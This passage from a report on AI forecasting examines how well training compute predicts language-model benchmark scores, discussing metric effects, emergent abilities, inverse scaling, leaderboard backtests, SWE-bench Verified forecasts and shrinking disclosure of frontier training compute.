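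If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, a model with a thousandth of the compute took about 2 × 10^22, roughly the same as the largest Pythia model. OpenAI's forecast therefore started about where the Pythia backtest ended, and it extrapolated ten times as far as the point at which the Pythia forecasts became unreliable. So a same-recipe forecast has worked at least once for what was probably the largest model of its time.

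However, OpenAI's forecast was for one score on part of one benchmark. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems can get worse as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues think that selecting problems or grouping them by difficulty may make forecasts more accurate, which would help explain why OpenAI's curve extrapolated further than theirs. Companies can also choose which forecasts to publish, and they have a reason to prefer successful ones.

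Meta made a similar forecast of Llama 3's performance on ARC-Challenge, using a two-step method like the one for OLMo 2. According to Bhagia and colleagues, the smaller models in this kind of forecast were trained with at least 5 per cent of the target model's compute, so Meta's forecast was a less demanding test than OpenAI's.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests on newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues rejected Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 because such families either have too few intermediate checkpoints or lack published token counts for each model. Developers of the leading closed models disclose even less. They probably know how well forecasts from their own smaller models have held up since GPT-4, but they have published little that would let anyone else check.

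## Why benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than training loss

Loss on ordinary text falls so regularly with compute that developers use the trend to plan their largest runs. Benchmark scores change less regularly, even when the training recipe stays fixed, as the OLMo 2 ladder's uneven forecasts showed. Much of this irregularity comes from how scores are calculated.

### From a probability to a mark

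Training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. A token assigned a 50 per cent probability has a loss of 0.69, and one assigned 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3. Every small gain in probability lowers the average a little, and the average covers so many tokens that chance variation on any one of them hardly affects it.

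A multiple-choice score starts from the same kind of probability but discards much of the information. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Out of everything it might write next, a small model gives Canberra 2 per cent and the other cities 1, 0.6 and 0.4 per cent. A larger model, which has seen more text about Australia, gives Canberra 4 per cent, Sydney 5, and the other two 0.6 and 0.4 as before. The score then comes out in four steps:

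1. The probability of the right answer doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, so the loss on it falls from 3.9 to 3.2.
2. The testing software ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Canberra gets 2 parts in 4 from the small model, or 50 per cent, but 4 parts in 10 from the larger one, or 40 per cent.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The small model gets a 1 and the larger model a 0.
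4. The benchmark score is the average of these marks over all the questions.

The larger model has improved on the quantity that scaling laws predict, and has lost a mark.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between compute and results. They used five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its result, which is 1 if results always improve with compute and 0 if the two are unrelated. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the probability of the right answer. Rescaling that probability to the listed options cut the share to 40 per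 cent, and marking answers right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to extrapolate because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. These tend to rise with compute along with that of the right answer, but very unevenly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. A model that gives the right option 40 per cent is marked correct if three wrong options share the rest equally, but not if one wrong option has the other 60 per cent. The Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, gives partial credit, but it hardly improved the correlations with compute because they are weakened when the probabilities are rescaled across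 the options.

The researchers add that these fluctuations don't average out over a benchmark, which seems only partly right. They measured correlations on single questions. The score on one question can correlate poorly with compute even while the benchmark average climbs steadily, because different questions flip at different model sizes. Forecasts for whole benchmarks have often come within a few points. But averaging can't remove a shift that affects many questions in the same direction, such as when a family of models picks up a common misconception.

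### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

Written answers have a different problem, because the model has to get a whole sequence of tokens right. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that each token is independently right with probability p, so an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L. The invented example below uses a ten-token answer and assumes that the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

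| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10^21 | 0.50 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10^22 | 0.25 | 78% | 8% |
| 10^23 | 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 10^24 | 0.0625 | 94% | 54% |

Models improve gradually with more compute, but their scores stay near zero and then rise steeply. A straight line through the scores of the two smallest models predicts less than 3 per cent at 10^24 FLOP, where the actual score is 54 per cent. On a test with 200 questions, the smaller of those two models would probably get none right and the larger would get one or two, so a forecaster might conclude that compute made no difference.

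This jump can be predicted from the negative logarithm of the score, which is ten times the loss per token and so also halves with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster can extend that pattern, which is a good reason to fit formulas to −log(pass rate) instead of the score itself. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the forecaster needs enough questions or attempts to record small models' occasional successes, as the Pythia backtest did with its thousands of attempts per problem. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also proposed very fine measurement as a way to predict abilities before they appear.

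### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not reveal it. Reports of such abilities multiplied in 2022, raising the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the metric. OpenAI's GPT-3 models seemed to learn four-digit addition suddenly when only fully correct sums counted. When the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance under the strict marking. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities labelled "emergent" in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. On tasks where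 Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score instead.

They did not claim that every jump is an illusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found some that remain when the metric changes. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data and tested them on twelve datasets. On eight, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam benchmark and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed. For MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark, the researchers also measured the probability of the right option, a smooth metric, and it stayed flat until the same loss.

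The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues have a convincing explanation. A model that gives each of the four options a 25 per cent probability gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the small models only improved towards that value. They were learning to assign equal probabilities, which takes no knowledge of the answers. The same effect may explain some of the smooth curves that seemed to eliminate previously reported jumps.

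Chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of tiny models on addition, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters: some could add longer numbers than they had practised on, and others did very badly at it. The clusters remained when the researchers used a smooth measure based on loss. They found something similar with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer and continued its training 80 times, on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, and others scored 25 per cent (chance level) or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy reached roughly chance level or better.

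One explanation for sudden jumps in benchmark scores is that the probability of learning a skill rises gradually with scale, so a curve with one model per size jumps wherever a run happens to succeed. Developers rarely train a large model twice, so they can't tell a lucky run from a typical one. The evidence comes from very small models, though, and it is unclear how much chance affects which skills a model learns in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

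Another explanation is that a flat average score hides changes that cancel out. According to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), performance on hard questions first falls with scale and then rises, while performance on easy questions rises, falls and rises again. These changes offset each other until performance on the easy questions recovers, and then the average rises sharply. Scoring easy and hard questions separately might therefore reveal changes that the average hides. However, the paper explains jumps that researchers already knew about, which is easier than predicting a new one.

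*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested, and both sides have good examples. This is a practical difficulty for forecasters because a series of small models can all score at chance on a task whether or not they are making hidden progress on it.

### How many tasks follow a trend

To find out how common irregular scores are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks such as HellaSwag, BoolQ and BIG-Bench. The usual claim is that a score follows a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, fitted such a line closely. On the other 28, scores got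 worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, scattered widely around a trend, showed no trend at all, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The 39 per cent measures how well a curve fits existing results, not how far a forecast for a larger model would miss. An S-shaped curve can fit a sudden rise well once the results are in. The test was easier than forecasting from compute in one respect, because it used each model's measured loss, which a forecaster would have to predict.

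The text used to measure the loss also matters. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a mixture that includes computer code. When they measured loss on C4 text kept out of training, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to be ahead, though the CoQA scores had not changed. The C4 models are probably bad at predicting code, which raises their measured loss without making them worse at conversation. Training compute doesn't depend on the text used to measure loss, but a forecast based only on compute can't distinguish the two groups of models.

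Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared results on ten tasks shared by the older study and a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the older study but followed a clean trend in the newer one. The older test used fewer answer options, which changes both the score for guessing and the wrong answers that compete with the right one. BoolQ showed a trend only in the older study, apparently because the newer study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise. The researchers excluded another benchmark, Social IQa, because one version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct.

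### Scores that fall as models grow

Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, is the hardest pattern to forecast. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. The organizers received 99 submissions, tested them on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and gave prizes to 11 tasks. In one, models had to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, models had to finish a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models tended to give the familiar one. The researchers think larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the instructions in front of them.

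The trends failed an extrapolation test months after the contest began. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scores fell with size and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. The largest PaLM model took about 4.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. The Pythia forecasts worked over a longer extrapolation than that, yet here the direction of the trend was wrong for seven of the 11 tasks.

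The contest results exaggerate the problem because the organizers chose tasks for their falling scores. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, which they did not test. Small models may guess, while medium-sized models do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing, and so score below chance. Large models may then manage the real task, in which case scores would fall only temporarily as models grew. But on a task that tested whether models ignore instructions planted in their input, performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

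The effect persists in newer models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9 to 11.3 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The models included Meta's Llama family up to 405 billion parameters. Larger models will always do worse on some problems by chance, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, average scores can rise with model size while performance on some problems falls.

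### Averages and better practice

One reply is that forecasters should predict averages over many tasks instead of single tasks. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of benchmarks. Suppose 40 tasks each jump from 0 to 100 per cent at some point, and the jumps are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute. Every task is unpredictable, but the average rises by a steady 25 points per order of magnitude. This is one reason to use a capability index. However, the trend continues only if more tasks jump beyond the fitted range, and it doesn't show which skill will come next. Someone who needs to know whether the next model can find software vulnerabilities gets little help from an average that also covers history and grammar.

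Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their result to current practice. They point out that neural networks were once hard to train and became reliable as researchers learned how, so better methods may make benchmark forecasts more reliable too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) supports some of this optimism, at least for loss. The researchers trained models with only 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. They could not see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were also easier to tune. The share of combinations that came within a small fixed margin of the best achievable loss grew from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

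Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the irregularity in small-model curves. It should matter less as models grow, which favours predictability near the frontier. However, the same paper warns that extrapolating loss compounds small errors. It also relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities when the pre-training data stay the same, even though researchers often can't predict those capabilities.

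### When the rise lies above the fitted models

Better tuning and finer metrics don't help if the small models really are making no progress on a task. In Du and colleagues' formula for such a task, the gain over guessing is zero while the loss is above some threshold, and follows an ordinary rising curve once the loss falls below it. If every model in the fit has a loss above the threshold, they all score at chance, and their scores would be the same whether the rise begins just beyond the largest model or needs a thousand times more compute.

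Adding another thousand small models would only confirm the flat line and make the forecast look more reliable than it is, because the standard error formula assumes the line continues and gives a narrower margin with each model added. Finding the threshold, which statisticians call a structural break, requires a model beyond it.

On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP score near chance. A forecaster who had only the models below that threshold would have drawn a nearly flat line. Llama 3.1-405B scored far above that line, with less than 100 times the threshold compute.

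A forecast for a mid-sized model that used only smaller ones would miss a jump just as badly as a forecast at the frontier, but at the frontier no larger models exist to show where the jump begins. Du and colleagues caution, however, that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales.

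## Backtests across models from many developers

A company that forecasts its own next model can keep its data, architecture and post-training fixed. Outside forecasters and regulators usually can't, because they compare models from dozens of developers who use different methods. Two backtests cover this harder case, both using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pimpale and colleagues used 38 models in early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues used several thousand in 2026.

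### Six ways to forecast a score

Both studies start from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table that the model-hosting company Hugging Face maintained until March 2025. Its second version scored every model on the same six benchmarks: GPQA, MATH Level 5, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU), BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-Bench), MuSR (multi-step reasoning) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

Pimpale and colleagues first replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that would reach the same loss according to a scaling law, as Owen had done in a 2024 study of predicting scores from compute. They counted only pre-training. Developers often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because small models are cheaper to run. The adjustment makes models with different splits between parameters and tokens easier to compare, but a forecaster can make it only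 if the developer publishes the parameter and token counts.

The simplest forecasts go straight from compute or release date to a score along an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × x + b))).

Here x is either the logarithm of compute or the date, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve starts near zero, rises fastest at 50 per cent and levels off towards 100.

The other four forecasts use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from compute or date, then use a sigmoid to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One measure is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The other is the first principal component, a weighted average of benchmark scores with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

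The researchers sorted the 38 models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They used an expanding window, fitting the curves to the first group and testing them on the second, then fitting them to the first two and testing them on the third, and so on.

### All models and frontier models

The first test measured how well each quantity predicts scores for all later models. The RMSE was 0.068 (6.8 points) for the first principal component, 0.080 for the arena rating, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date.

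The two most accurate predictors are available only after a model exists, since one is its arena rating and the other is a principal component that requires its scores on the other five benchmarks. Of the two quantities a forecaster can know in advance, compute did better, with a typical error of about 10 points. On Denain's GPQA Diamond trend, a gain of that size takes about seven times the compute.

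In the second test, the researchers followed each path from compute or date all the way to the score, and they counted errors only on frontier models. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points:

| Input | All models, direct | Frontier, direct | Frontier, through arena rating | Frontier, through principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10.2 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 14.6 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

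The error in predicting capabilities directly from training compute is a sixth larger for frontier models than for all models. This is weak evidence that compute predicts capabilities less well near the frontier.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different curves. The researchers fitted the first to all earlier models and the second only to earlier frontier models. A curve fitted to fewer points is less stable, so some of the extra error may come from the fit rather than from the models being predicted.

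The frontier group is also small. Even if the researchers knew the all-model error exactly, distinguishing 11.9 from 10.2 with reasonable confidence would take about seventy independent errors. The test set has only about 28 models, most of them not on the frontier. Each model contributes up to six errors, one per benchmark, but these are not independent, because a model that is unexpectedly good at one benchmark is usually good at others. Pimpale and colleagues expect the frontier figures to be noisier.

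Unlike the error from compute, the error from release date falls from 14.6 points for all models to 12.5 for frontier models. This makes sense because developers release small and large models in the same month, so the date can't separate them, and keeping only the best models removes most of the small ones. Selecting the frontier should help compute too, since it removes models with poor recipes, yet the error from compute rises. That is mild evidence that compute predicts capabilities less well near the frontier. But predicting through the principal component lowers the frontier error from compute to 10.5 points, almost the same as for all models.

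The comparison between date and compute is also imperfect, because the two rows don't cover the same models. A small model that outscores everything trained with less compute is on the compute frontier, but it isn't on the date frontier if an earlier, larger model scored higher. Date was the better predictor on two of the three frontier paths, probably in part because it also reflects improvements in methods and compute doesn't.

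The arena path from compute shows that a line can fit the data well and still forecast poorly. Over the full data, every straight line from compute or date to a general measure accounted for at least 91 per cent of the variation among frontier models, but in the backtest the path from compute through the arena rating had an error of almost 20 points. Part of the good fit comes from how the researchers chose the points. A frontier model is one that no model to its left on the chart outscores, so frontier points can only rise from left to right, and a rising line will fit them fairly well whatever the underlying relation is.

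None of the 38 models used more than about 10^25 FLOP in training, judging by the parameter and token counts the researchers list. The frontier in this backtest therefore consists of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, which used at most a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute.

### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published a forecast for SWE-bench Verified that can now be checked. The benchmark is a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

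These backtests forecast from release date, using the arena rating as an intermediate step. They leave out compute because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so the result can't show how well compute would have done. It does test whether a trend fitted to older models still holds when methods change, as any forecast from compute must.

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the issues with a simple scaffold of three tools, and 62 per cent with the best public scaffold known to use it. The researchers therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54 per cent with simple tools and 87 per cent with the best scaffolds.

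At the start of 2026 the record was 80.9 per cent. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had set it in November 2025. The 87 per cent forecast was 6 points too high, within this path's typical backtest error of 9.5 points.

The forecast for simple tools was much less accurate. SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard runs every model in the same minimal agent with only a command line, which is probably no more help than the three tools in the forecast. A table in *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 74.4 per cent on that leaderboard in November 2025, 20 points above the forecast. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports a fresh run that month, in which the top score was 76.8 per cent and ten models scored 70 or more.

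Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it ignored the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. Many of the top entries on the bash-only leaderboard are reasoning models, so the forecast was too low, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned it might be. It also implied that the best scaffolds would still add 33 points in January 2026. The actual difference was about 6 points, probably because developers had by then trained their models to work well with plain tools.

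The benchmark is too flawed to show how accurate the 87 per cent forecast was. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59 per cent of them, or about 82 issues, such as tests that reject a correct solution because it uses a different function name. If nobody could solve those issues, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the forecast could not have come true.

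Later models went far past that limit. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent on its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard with the same minimal agent. The model left at most 15 issues unsolved, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Either the auditors were too pessimistic or the model had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI found evidence for the second explanation in earlier models. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some issues.

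Other checks suggest that some scores are too high. *SWE-ABS* added stricter tests, and Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 74.4 to 58 per cent, although the ranking of the leading models hardly changed. Epoch AI estimates in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5 to 10 per cent of the issues contain errors. It also reports that upgrading its scaffold and test settings in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so the testing software alone could make a forecast wrong by several points.

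These flaws are too small to explain the forecast's error for agents with simple tools. Pimpale and colleagues expected such agents to reach 90 per cent only in January 2028. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95 per cent in the Vals AI runs. Even if a tenth of its successes were undeserved, it would have scored about 85 per cent, and done so well over a year before the forecast date for 90.

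The same leaderboard also allows a comparison by training compute. Grok 4, the largest known training run, solved 57.8 per cent of the issues with the minimal agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a smaller model released a month later, solved 60.8 per cent, and the full GPT-5 solved 69. With 500 issues, the 3-point difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini could be due to chance, but a forecaster who ranked these models by training compute would have expected Grok 4 to be clearly ahead. The result shows how badly a forecast for a single benchmark can go, but it is weaker evidence about general ability, because coding is one skill among many and Grok 4 did better on GPQA Diamond.

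### Several thousand open-weight models

Zhang and colleagues forecast the capability boundary, which only the top 2 per cent of models exceed, rather than the scores of particular models. Their data include about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, with release dates from 2022 to 2026. Most are versions of published base models that companies and hobbyists fine-tuned. The researchers assign each version the pre-training compute of its base model.

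The boundary also follows a sigmoid, with two extra constants:

boundary = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + β × log10(C)))).

C is pre-training compute. The curve rises from a floor of y0 to a ceiling of y0 + L, while a and β set where it rises and how steeply. Pimpale and colleagues used curves that always approach 100 per cent, but this one can level off lower. The fitting procedure counts a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so that the curve follows the top of the data instead of the middle.

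For the backtest, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and tested it on the next, which gave three tests per benchmark.

On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the coverage error stayed within 2 points in all three tests. It was larger on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, IFEval, where too many newer models scored above the boundary, mainly in the earliest test.

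A coverage error within 2 points is a loose standard. An error of −2 means that 4 per cent of models exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. A boundary that is too high always meets the standard, because the error can never rise above +2.

Comparing the sigmoid with a flat line, which gives every model the same boundary regardless of compute, helps to show how much compute contributes. The flat line's coverage error on the next period averaged 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the sigmoid. The researchers also compared the two on pinball loss, which takes into account how far each score is from the boundary and so penalizes a boundary that is much too high. On this measure the sigmoid beat the flat line by about 21 per cent on later models and 24 per cent on the models used for the fit. Compute was therefore almost as informative one quarter later as at the time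 of the fit, though its contribution was moderate in both cases.

Fine-tuning brings the largest gains on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks whose boundaries moved. Base models score far below the boundary on both, but close to it on MMLU-Pro, where the boundary was stable. Compute seems to predict the attainable score best when most of the ability comes from pre-training, and less well when the ability depends on methods that developers are still improving.

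Zhang and colleagues also combined the six benchmarks into principal components. The first three accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation between models, but only the first clearly rose with compute. This fits the result from Pimpale and colleagues, whose best frontier forecast from compute used the first principal component as an intermediate step. Compute helps predict the general ability that all the benchmarks share, but it is of little use for predicting whether a model is unusually strong in one area compared with its overall level.

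### Few large models in the tests

The backtest is less informative about compute than its thousands of models suggest. Zhang and colleagues list the 26 base models that appear at least ten times in a period. One of them, Meta's Llama 3-8B, accounts for 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. These models all have the same value on the compute axis, so the differences between their scores show how much fine-tuning can change a score. Only differences between base models can show how scores change with compute.

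Llama 3-8B and several other base models appear in one period after another, so many of the "later" models are fine-tuned versions of old ones. The tests are therefore good evidence about whether fine-tuners kept finding improvements, but weaker evidence about whether new base models follow the same curve.

Only ten of the 1,115 models listed for the last period have more than 14 billion parameters, and all ten are versions of Llama 2-70B, an old model by then. Among the newer models, the most common of the larger ones is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. If Alibaba trained it on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version, training took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of Grok 4's compute.

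The list omits base models with fewer than ten versions, so the test may also have included a few larger ones. But a handful of models is too few to test a boundary that one model in fifty should exceed. Among nine models, the expected number above the boundary is 0.18, so finding none would be normal whether the boundary was right or much too high.

### The maths boundary at the high-compute end

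Zhang and colleagues also checked the boundaries by evaluating about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, including models released up to March 2026. Some came from base families that did not exist when the leaderboard closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

On most benchmarks, nearly all the new models still scored below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard. This is a better test of a change in recipe than the quarterly backtests, because new model families differ from old ones in their data and training. The result is good evidence that the relation between compute and attainable scores can last for a year or more.

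MATH Level 5 was the main exception. Its boundary moved up mostly at high compute, so forecasts from the old curve would have been about right for small models but too low for larger ones.

This is the clearest sign in either study that forecasts from compute get worse towards the top of the range. The actual scores were above the predicted ones, as one would expect if new training methods had improved the models. The methods may have worked better on models that had already learned enough to benefit from them, or developers may have applied them to their larger models first. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

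"High-compute" here means high for open-weight models. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, near the upper end of this range. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models of that size now score close to the ceiling on MATH Level 5. The boundary therefore moved among models that many companies can afford to train, but this doesn't show whether it also moved at 10^26 FLOP.

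They expected that a boundary might shift like this. They note that a new type of recipe could raise the attainable score at the same compute, which would show up as too many models above the old boundary. They suggest refitting the curve when this happens. That works for a forecaster who updates every few months, but the new curve is available only after the models that changed it have come out.

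### No test beyond the fitted range

Zhang and colleagues limited the quarterly backtests to the range of compute that the two periods shared "to avoid extrapolation". This was sensible for their purpose, because errors on larger models could have come either from a change in the trend or from extending the curve too far.

However, the restriction removes the case that matters most for the frontier. The most common large base models in the first period, which ended in June 2024, had about 70 billion parameters. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which took nearly five times as much compute as Llama 3-70B. A forecaster in June would have wanted to know how well the boundary predicted scores for such a model.

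The small coverage errors therefore support only the claim that, when a new open-weight model falls within the range of compute that earlier models covered, the old boundary usually gives a reasonable idea of the best score developers can get from it on benchmarks other than maths. The 2.2-point average does not measure how far off a forecast for the next larger model would be.

### Closed frontier models

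Zhang and colleagues separately fitted closed models from the leading companies, using public evaluations and only models with a known compute figure. There are far fewer such models than on the open leaderboard.

On GPQA Diamond, scores clearly rose with compute. The sigmoid and a more flexible curve that can bend in several places gave similar results, so there was no obvious sign of a break within the range of these models. On MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, there was no pattern of scores improving with compute.

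Denain, by contrast, found that scores on MATH Level 5 rose about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute. Both results can be right, because Denain's data included many weaker models with low scores, while the best closed models had little room left to improve their scores. A trend that is steep across the whole range may therefore not help forecasters distinguish the top models.

The GPQA result favors compute as a predictor, but it is a fit to models that already existed. The researchers did not hold out the newest or largest closed models and predict them from the others, as they did with time on the open leaderboard. Most compute figures for closed models are also estimates by outsiders, so a curve that fits them closely could still predict the next model badly.

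## Few models at the top, and the choice of curve

Zhang and colleagues could include a closed model in their frontier fit only if somebody had worked out its training compute. Anyone who fits a curve near the frontier has the same problem, because few developers train models that large and many of them keep the compute secret. That leaves so few points that a forecast can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

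### Why so few models are that large

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about 100 million dollars, that models in development would cost about 1 billion, and that costs were heading for 5 to 10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which reports these remarks, also cites an academic estimate that costs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from 100 million dollars in 2024 to only about 580 million in 2026, but few developers can spend even that much on one model.

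Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The median since 2010 is three a year. The number of models above any fixed threshold grows over time. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, and the report projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its more cautious scenario and 80 in its more aggressive one. But the largest run also keeps growing, so forecasters will have more models to fit a curve to but still only a few close to the one they want to predict.

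Competing uses for chips, as well as money, limit how many huge models a company trains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs the size of GPT-4. But companies also need those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who called such experiments essential before a company commits to a long pre-training run. A leading company therefore trains many small models and very few huge ones, and outsiders rarely see results from the small ones.

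### Large models with no compute figure

Most of the compute figures in Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP are estimates. Inflection AI's Inflection-2 is the only model for which Epoch AI cites a total directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI labels nine entries high-precision, mostly because the developer published the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Another fourteen are low-precision and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, have no number. For 22 further models, Epoch AI couldn't tell whether they were above or below 10^25 FLOP.

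Some of the low-precision compute estimates, such as those for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, come from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to models with known compute, then uses it to estimate a model's compute from its score. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which adds more scatter to any fit that uses them. Epoch AI did not try the method on o1, because reasoning models also gain points from inference compute. Denain had no figure for o1 either, so it is missing from the GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 trends, as are many other top-scoring models.

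Disclosure has worsened since then. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 systems released up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed system from 2026. Costa selected the systems by hand, so these shares don't describe all models. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI (2026), reports in its *AI Index Report 2026* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. It also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

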